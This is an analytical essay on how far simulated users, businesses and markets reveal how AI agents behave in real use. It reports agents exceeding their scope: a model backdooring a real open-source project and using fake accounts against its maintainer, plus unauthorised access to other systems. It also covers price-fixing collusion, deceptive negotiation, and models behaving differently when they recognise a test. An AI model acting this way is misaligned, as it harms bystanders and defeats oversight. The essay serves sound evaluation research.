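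Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 49 per cent of 45 failures with simulated users to the agent alone, compared with 24 per cent of failures with human users. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's own errors and too little on helping people who misunderstand it.

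Zhou and colleagues think the agent does better partly because simulated customers volunteer everything it needs. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) found some evidence against this. Seven language models played the customer in 375 tasks from later versions of τ-bench, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent, depending on which model played the customer. Simulated users most often broke their instructions by giving information before the agent asked for it. When they did, the agent's pass rate was about 4 percentage points lower on average, though the direction of the effect varied. When they abandoned their goals, it was about 52 points lower.

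Early disclosure still changes the test. In successful conversations, it let the agent make about one fewer tool call, so the agent passed without doing some of the work the task was supposed to require. However, Jain and Sandhu measured whether simulated users followed the script, not whether they behaved like people, and some real customers also start by giving their order number.

All these success rates depend on automatic grading, which Zhou and colleagues' participants often disagreed with. They considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the grading program failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it passed. The program may still be right in these cases, since a customer may be delighted with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. But a shop can't learn much from the pass rate about whether its customers are satisfied.

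### Participants are simulating customers too

The people in both studies were playing roles. Someone following a script about returning a water bottle brings their own typing style and patience, but doesn't own the bottle, won't lose money if the agent gets it wrong, and pursues a goal chosen by the script's author. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) adds that human role-play is inconsistent from one person to another.

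This matters more for a sale than for a simple return, because the customer's main decision in a sale is whether to buy at all. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, Chen gave a language model everything said so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then classified both the real and the simulated message.

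Customers who never bought resisted the sale in 25.1 per cent of their real messages, but in only 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. Where a real customer wrote "Busy", for example, the simulated one asked about the price. On a scale from 0 to 4, the simulation overstated interest by 0.40 for people who didn't buy and by 0.09 for those who did. Chen argues that the difference between the two groups shows that the simulation fails to imitate people who are losing interest.

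However, a perfect simulator would also show such a difference. Suppose that after the same conversation, half of real customers write "Busy" and never buy, and the other half ask the price and do buy. Because the conversation is the same for both groups, a perfect simulator writes "Busy" half the time for each. It then seems too keen compared with the customers who didn't buy and too reluctant compared with those who did.

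By default, this simulator made both groups too interested, which a perfect simulator wouldn't do. When Chen told it it could be uninterested or impatient, the errors became +0.10 for people who didn't buy and −0.19 for those who did. Chen says the instruction merely moved the error from one group to the other, but a good simulator could produce the same figures. The evidence that simulated customers are too interested by default is therefore stronger than the evidence that instructions can't fix the problem.

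### Newer simulators and harder tests

Researchers are now trying to base simulated users on real conversations instead of writing better prompts. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, describe a system that reads a conversation, works out how its user behaves, and turns this into instructions for a language model. They tested it on 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected. It reproduced the agent's success rates and failures better than other persona-based methods. It was competitive, though not always best, at resembling people, and the two kinds of measure ranked the methods differently. To imitate a particular person, the system first reads that person's whole conversation, so Kantharuban and Mueller can't rule out that information about the outcome leaks into the simulation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*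 (2026) reports that specially trained simulators gave AI assistants ratings closer to people's than prompted simulators did.

A test of a simulated user can miss serious faults. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people who had worked in the service industry rated the realism of simulated complainants at 4.12 out of 5 on average. A simulated customer could get that score and still accept work that no real customer would.

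In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a different team from the one that built the likeness index, deliberately gave simulated users faults like this. They told some to approve broken work, others to favour one agent, and others to pursue a different goal, then checked whether existing measures gave them lower scores. Three sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten faults, and none detected the favouritism. The behavioural part of the likeness index ranked normal simulated users above those told to approve broken work only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The team's own measures detected all ten faults, but this is less impressive because the team designed them with these gaps in mind.

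The faults also occur when nobody introduces them on purpose. In one task, a real user had asked for a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the logo and banner as image files, while another wrote only prompts that the user could paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users are most useful for finding faults, because a developer can usually confirm a fault without knowing whether the simulated user was realistic. If a customer service agent sends a refund to the wrong card, the developer can see the error in the database. The developer still needs to check that the simulated user didn't cause the problem by inventing an order number. A test that finds no faults is much weaker evidence that the agent works, since simulated users may never send the two-word replies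 that confuse it.

Simulated users can also repeat the same request many times in different words, which few people would agree to do. In Yao and colleagues' original test, GPT-4o passed 61 per cent of the shop tasks, but its chance of passing the same task all eight times in eight attempts was under 25 per cent. This is good evidence that the agent was unreliable, even if the percentages would have been different with real customers.

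Ranking several agents is harder, but it doesn't require accurate success rates. If a simulated user makes every agent look ten points better, their order stays the same, but it can change if some agents benefit more than others. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems handle people's emotions, each of two simulated users favoured the agent built on its own model. With those agents left out, the two rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, and at 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites another study that found a strong correlation with human rankings, but only for maths tutoring and writing documents.

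Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared simulated users' rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 sessions per agent. A language model classified the reactions, so the real users' ranking may contain errors too. Of the 36 possible pairs of agents, the most accurate simulated user put about 30 in the same order as real users did. The simulated user with the best overall score, which also counts likeness to people, matched on about 26. Guessing would match on 18 on average. A developer could use such a ranking to drop the worst agents, but not to choose between two close ones.

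Before trusting a ranking, a developer should check that simulated users built on several companies' models produce similar results, and compare those results with a ranking from human users on some of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a small set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain.

Estimating how often an agent will succeed with real customers requires the strongest evidence. The people in the comparison have to resemble those customers, including in how they write, because an average can hide a group that the agent serves badly. A shop could let the agent handle a small share of its real requests, with staff ready to take over, and compare the results with the simulation's forecast. These customers would have real orders at stake, and some would give up halfway through.

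## Simulated settings and societies as tests of AI behaviour

Developers also test AI systems in larger simulations, where a system might run a shop for a year, trade in a market or move through a computer network. Unlike τ-bench, which checks whether the agent did the one right thing for one customer, these tests often have no single right outcome, and researchers watch how the system behaves throughout, including whether it lies, colludes or exceeds its instructions. They can't swap a simulated market for a real one and keep everything else the same, so it is harder to tell whether a result transfers, meaning that it also holds in the target.

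### Four conclusions from a simulated test

People use these tests to conclude that a failure can happen, that one system is safer than another, that failures occur at a certain rate, or that failures will not occur. These conclusions need very different amounts of evidence.

A single run can show that a failure is possible. If an AI shop assistant promises a simulated customer a refund and then decides not to pay it, the developer knows that the system can do this. As with simulated users, the developer still has to check that the simulation didn't cause the failure and that similar circumstances could arise in a real shop. Edmonds and ní Aodha recommend using policy models in the same way, to search for possible failures.

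Comparing AI systems or estimating how often they make errors requires a simulation that matches real conditions more closely. Suppose two assistants handle refund requests from honest customers and from liars. If one in ten simulated customers lies but four in ten do in the real shop, the simulated error rates could be wrong, and so could the ranking of the two assistants.

| | Assistant A fails | Assistant B fails |
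|---|---|---|
| With honest customers | 1% | 3% |
| With liars | 30% | 15% |
| Overall in the simulation | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Overall in the real shop | 12.6% | 7.8% |

The simulation perfectly reproduces each assistant's behaviour with each kind of customer but still ranks the assistants in the wrong order. A simulation's ranking of two systems carries over to real use if its errors affect both about equally, or are small compared with the difference between the systems.

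A simulated failure rate applies to real use only if the system behaves in each simulated situation as it would in the real one, and the situations occur in realistic proportions. A developer who knows what share of real customers lie can correct the proportions, as in the last row of the table, but nobody knows that share before a new product is on sale.

### No failures in 3,000 runs

Runs without a failure cannot prove that a system will never fail, however many there are, but they can put an upper bound on its failure rate. If a system fails in a share *p* of runs, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is therefore about 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance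 of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent.

Even this may not be very reassuring, because a system that has a million conversations a day could fail in a thousand of them and still be within the bound.

The bound also applies only to situations like those in the simulation. Suppose that 2 per cent of real situations are of a kind that the developer left out. The test provides no evidence about them, so the system might fail in every one, and the bound becomes

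0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

Three million clean runs of the same simulation would only lower the upper limit on the overall failure rate to 2.0 per cent. Adding 30 clean runs of the kind of situation it left out would put the upper limit for those situations at about 10 per cent and lower the overall limit to about 0.3 per cent. A developer with a clean result should therefore look for what the simulation left out before running it more times.

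The runs may also be less independent than they look. If a developer writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times, and failure depends mostly on the scenario, the test is closer to 30 runs than to 3,000, and the bound is about 10 per cent. The 2 per cent may rise, because people who want free goods will look for the situations in which the system gives them away.

### Vending-Bench and Project Vend

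A simulated vending machine and a real shop show how much an omission from a simulation can matter. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe a test built by their company, Andon Labs. An AI agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate the machine, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o, another language model, writes the wholesalers' replies using information about the real companies.

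A formula simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a normal price, a normal level of sales and a number for how strongly sales respond to price. The program then adjusts sales for the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety of products on offer, and adds some random noise.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in money and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in two of its five runs, it failed to increase its starting $500. In the shortest run, it tried to stock products that hadn't arrived, announced that it was closing the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. This shows that a capable model can break down during a long, simple task. Five runs are too few to tell how often this happens, since two bad runs out of five are compatible with a long-run rate from about 5 to 85 per cent.

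Anthropic, which develops Claude, then worked with Andon Labs to open a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the later part of the experiment. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius and lost money. Anthropic reports that a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also told some customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, let customers talk it into discounts, and gave away some products, including a tungsten cube.

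The original Vending-Bench could not have revealed the weakness for giving discounts, no matter how many times Andon Labs ran it, because its customers were simulated by a formula and had no way to talk to the agent. In the office, employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and handling requests for things like free cubes was a large part of its job.

Other problems did carry over. Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to be a person who would deliver products in a blue blazer, and repeatedly tried to email Anthropic's security team. The details differ from the simulated agent's appeal to the FBI, but both agents lost track of their situation and escalated. The simulation was therefore a useful warning that such a thing could happen, though its profits were a poor guide to the shop's. (The two tests used different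 versions of Claude, so the simulation isn't the only possible reason for the difference in profits.)

Parts of the real shop were also simulated. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and the email tool couldn't send messages to the outside world. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) also acknowledges that customers who constantly try to fool the agents help find faults but may make the test less realistic.

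In the second phase, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools and instructions to check costs and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

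The shop may have looked more robust partly because its customers had lost interest in attacking it. Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. It sensibly let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop too, and they found new ways to get things for free.

Andon Labs used what it learned from running real vending machines to improve its simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year and includes delays and suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. This approach is close to KIDS, since the new details come from evidence about the target, but it depends on someone having run a real business first.

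### Comparing systems

*Vending-Bench 2* also shows how a ranking can depend on the setting. In July 2026, TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 came first when each model ran its business alone, with an average of $11,182 over five runs. In a competitive version, where the agents could email and trade with each other, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400 and Claude Opus 5 second with about $7,000. A buyer might reasonably choose a different agent depending on whether it will have competitors.

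Ranking models by money earned can also give nearly the reverse of ranking them by safety. Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* says Opus 4.8 had largely given up the deceptive negotiating of earlier models. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents another simulated vending business, observes that final outcomes show little about why agents succeed or fail. Researchers have to read what the agents wrote to each other. In the competitive test, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it.

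In its other business simulations, Andon Labs also found that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. This is ample evidence that the model can collude when collusion is profitable, but 12 runs are too few to show precisely how often it does so. The result is compatible with a collusion rate of anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent, even in the same simulations.

Tests in real businesses don't necessarily compare models better than simulations do. Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk with the same title as the original paper, Petersson (2026) reports that the café lost about $6,000 in a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting fixed costs. GPT-5.5 then took over and seemed to do better. But Gemini had managed the café's opening, when newspaper coverage brought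 unusual demand, and with only one café the two models couldn't be tested side by side.

When the team asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it replied that the records contained no sales outside those hours. This was a mistake because the café had never been open at those times. A developer makes the same mistake when they are reassured that a failure didn't appear in a test that gave it no chance to occur.

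Because there is only one café, Petersson proposes copying a real business and continuing the copy as a simulation. On one of the radio stations, Gemini had played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. Andon Labs copied the station's history up to the request and replayed it 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never.

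This is a much better comparison than the café provided, because every model faced the same request with the same history. The difference between Grok and the two models that refused is too large to be luck. But a model with no failures in 25 runs could still fail up to 11 per cent of the time, and the result concerns only one request for one song.

### A simulated market that release would change

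Some harms appear only when many AI agents deal with each other. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated economy from Microsoft Research, some agents act for customers and others for businesses. The customer agents search for suitable businesses, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and buy. The customers and businesses come from synthetic data, so the researchers know what each customer wants and can compare the customers' gains with those from the best possible purchases. They can also add a manipulative business and see which customer agents it fools.

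The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them the right businesses to choose from, but did much worse with more realistic search. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received. In these experiments, a business gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from answering quickly as from offering better quality.

This is good evidence that a market of AI agents *can* reward speed over quality. The size of the advantage probably won't transfer, because real businesses would notice it and adapt. While few customers use AI agents, a restaurant has little reason to answer within a second. Once half of them do, every restaurant will want software that answers instantly, and speed will no longer give any of them an advantage. The bias would remain, but customers would then suffer from their agents' careless choices among equally fast offers.

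The Lucas critique applies especially strongly here, because releasing the product that developers are testing acts as the change in policy. A simulation based on last year's market may no longer describe the market once the product is released. Researchers can let the simulated businesses adapt, but they have to guess how, because the evidence comes from markets in which AI agents are still rare.

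After wide release, many copies of the same system also act at once. Anthropic warned after the first phase of its shop that agents based on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. The mistakes of a thousand different shop managers would partly cancel out, but a thousand copies of Claudius might all buy metal cubes in the same week. A test of one agent in an otherwise ordinary economy would not reveal this, even if it measured that agent's behaviour perfectly.

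### Replaying a real incident

A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, allowed researchers to compare simulated and real conduct. AISI ran its cybersecurity tests on a simulated computer network, but the agents could also reach the open internet, and some safety filters were off. During one test, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had no part in it. In the most serious case, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), the model submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI says it caused no real-world harm.

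The raw counts support only modest conclusions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), but that rate applies to a difficult hacking exercise with the filters off, not to ordinary use. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The article rightly calls this "a count, not a rate", since one Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of the actions and AISI hasn't shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

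AISI then recreated the situation as a simulation. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explains that researchers gave the model a summary of what the agent had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks.

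Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often concluded in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

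If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed that nobody could be hurt, evidence against that belief should have reduced the attacks. The statement that the target was real may not have convinced the model, since a tester might write the same thing, and in the replay the statement was false. But the model's answers to the direct question count against this explanation, because they show that it could draw the right conclusion from the same information.

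Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, at least for concluding that a failure can happen. The original targets were real, and the agent could have harmed them even though it had concluded otherwise.

Anthropic ran its own replay, starting each run from the same point in the original record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while the rates for three other models ranged from 0 to 13 per cent. These figures are useful for comparing how the models behave once they reach that point, but they do not show how often the models would attack in general, because most runs may never reach it.

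AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and greater awareness of being tested. The newer models should also be safer in use if training explains the improvement, but they may not be if test awareness explains it.

### Systems that recognise a test

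When researchers test an AI system in a simulated setting, the system is real and only its surroundings are simulated, so it may notice the simulation and behave differently. A model of water demand doesn't have this problem, because its households are simulated too and can't notice that they are in a model.

AI systems could already recognise many tests in 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were tests. From a random pair containing one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test 83 per cent of the time. People would have done so 92 per cent of the time, but much stronger models have appeared since.

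Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and there is evidence that it does. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, and in some cases the model then misbehaved somewhat more. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers altered the model's recognition while keeping the test the same, though suppressing the features may have had other effects.

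Recognising a simulation can also make a system behave worse. In a *Vending-Bench 2* run that Petersson describes, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were simulated. By contrast, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing deal as risky and "probably against the rules", and that awareness of the simulation sometimes led it to consider what punishments the designers might have programmed. Because recognition can make behaviour better or worse, researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate.

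A comparison between two systems is less reliable if one recognises tests more often than the other. Test recognition weakens clean results most. If a system behaves well because it recognises the simulation, every real situation differs from the simulated ones in a way that matters. The simulations could then leave out 100 per cent of situations instead of 2 per cent, and 3,000 clean runs would put no limit on the failure rate.

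In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage in the four models they tested. In its own account of the work, AISI calls this encouraging but adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. The tests can't distinguish a model that is waiting for a better opportunity from one that would never attempt sabotage.

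Making tests more realistic helps somewhat. Petersson reports that agents in copies of real businesses show fewer signs of recognising a simulation, particularly in the first few turns. In a live demonstration, an agent in a copied shop answered that it was running a real shop on Union Street. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a system that had recognised the test could give the same answer.

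It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real setting for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, the models were connected to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A system that behaves well only when it thinks people are real can do harm when it is wrongly told that they are simulated. Developers therefore have a reason to want the same conduct in real and simulated settings, besides making tests informative.

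### Staged release and monitoring

Some harms can be studied safely only in simulation. Nobody can responsibly let an AI system attack real software projects to find out how often it succeeds, and the AISI incident shows what can happen when a test of dangerous abilities reaches the outside world. This is a strong reason to run such simulations, and to stop a release when they reveal a serious fault, but it doesn't make a result that reveals no fault any more informative.

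Staged release can supply some of the missing evidence. The developer first gives the system to a small group of users, with limited powers and with staff ready to step in, and extends access only if it behaves well. Each stage can also test the simulation if the developer records the simulation's predictions beforehand. Suppose it predicts failures in at most 0.1 per cent of conversations, which would be no more than about two in the first 2,000. If there are 12, the simulation has left something out. The developer can read the 12 failures, add the missing situations and test again.

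Real conversations also help when nothing goes wrong. A developer can take 500 of them and count how many resemble nothing in the simulation. If there are ten, the simulation leaves out about 2 per cent of real conversations, and the developer can use that measurement in the earlier calculation instead of a guess.

In 2025, Andon Labs had AI agents run seven vending machines for more than 500 users. Andon Labs says its staff could read almost every exchange with a customer. Other AI agents checked short stretches of the record for obvious misconduct, and a reasoning model later reviewed longer stretches for lies that the short ones wouldn't reveal. One agent let a customer buy $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Another tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms for a customer, but a human reviewer stopped the email. These faults were amusing with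 seven machines but could have been ruinous in a chain of several thousand shops.

Monitoring also misses incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for incidents like the four described above and found three. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan, and found no others as serious. In the July incident, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems, but the agents had already acted. A bystander who read the harmful code had publicly warned the project's maintainer about it.

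A small release can't reveal everything a large one will. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations has only a 2 per cent chance of appearing in the first 2,000. A few hundred customers with AI agents won't lead restaurants to change how quickly they answer, so effects on the market may appear only once the product is difficult to withdraw. Releasing it to most customers in one town would reveal more about the market than releasing it to the same number of people scattered across a country.

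Staged release is also the wrong way to learn about failures so serious that they must not happen even once. To prevent them, a developer can limit what the system can do, for instance by keeping it off the internet or requiring a person to approve each payment. AISI concluded from its own incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. People still have to test these limits, but they can do that without predicting how often the system would try to get around them.
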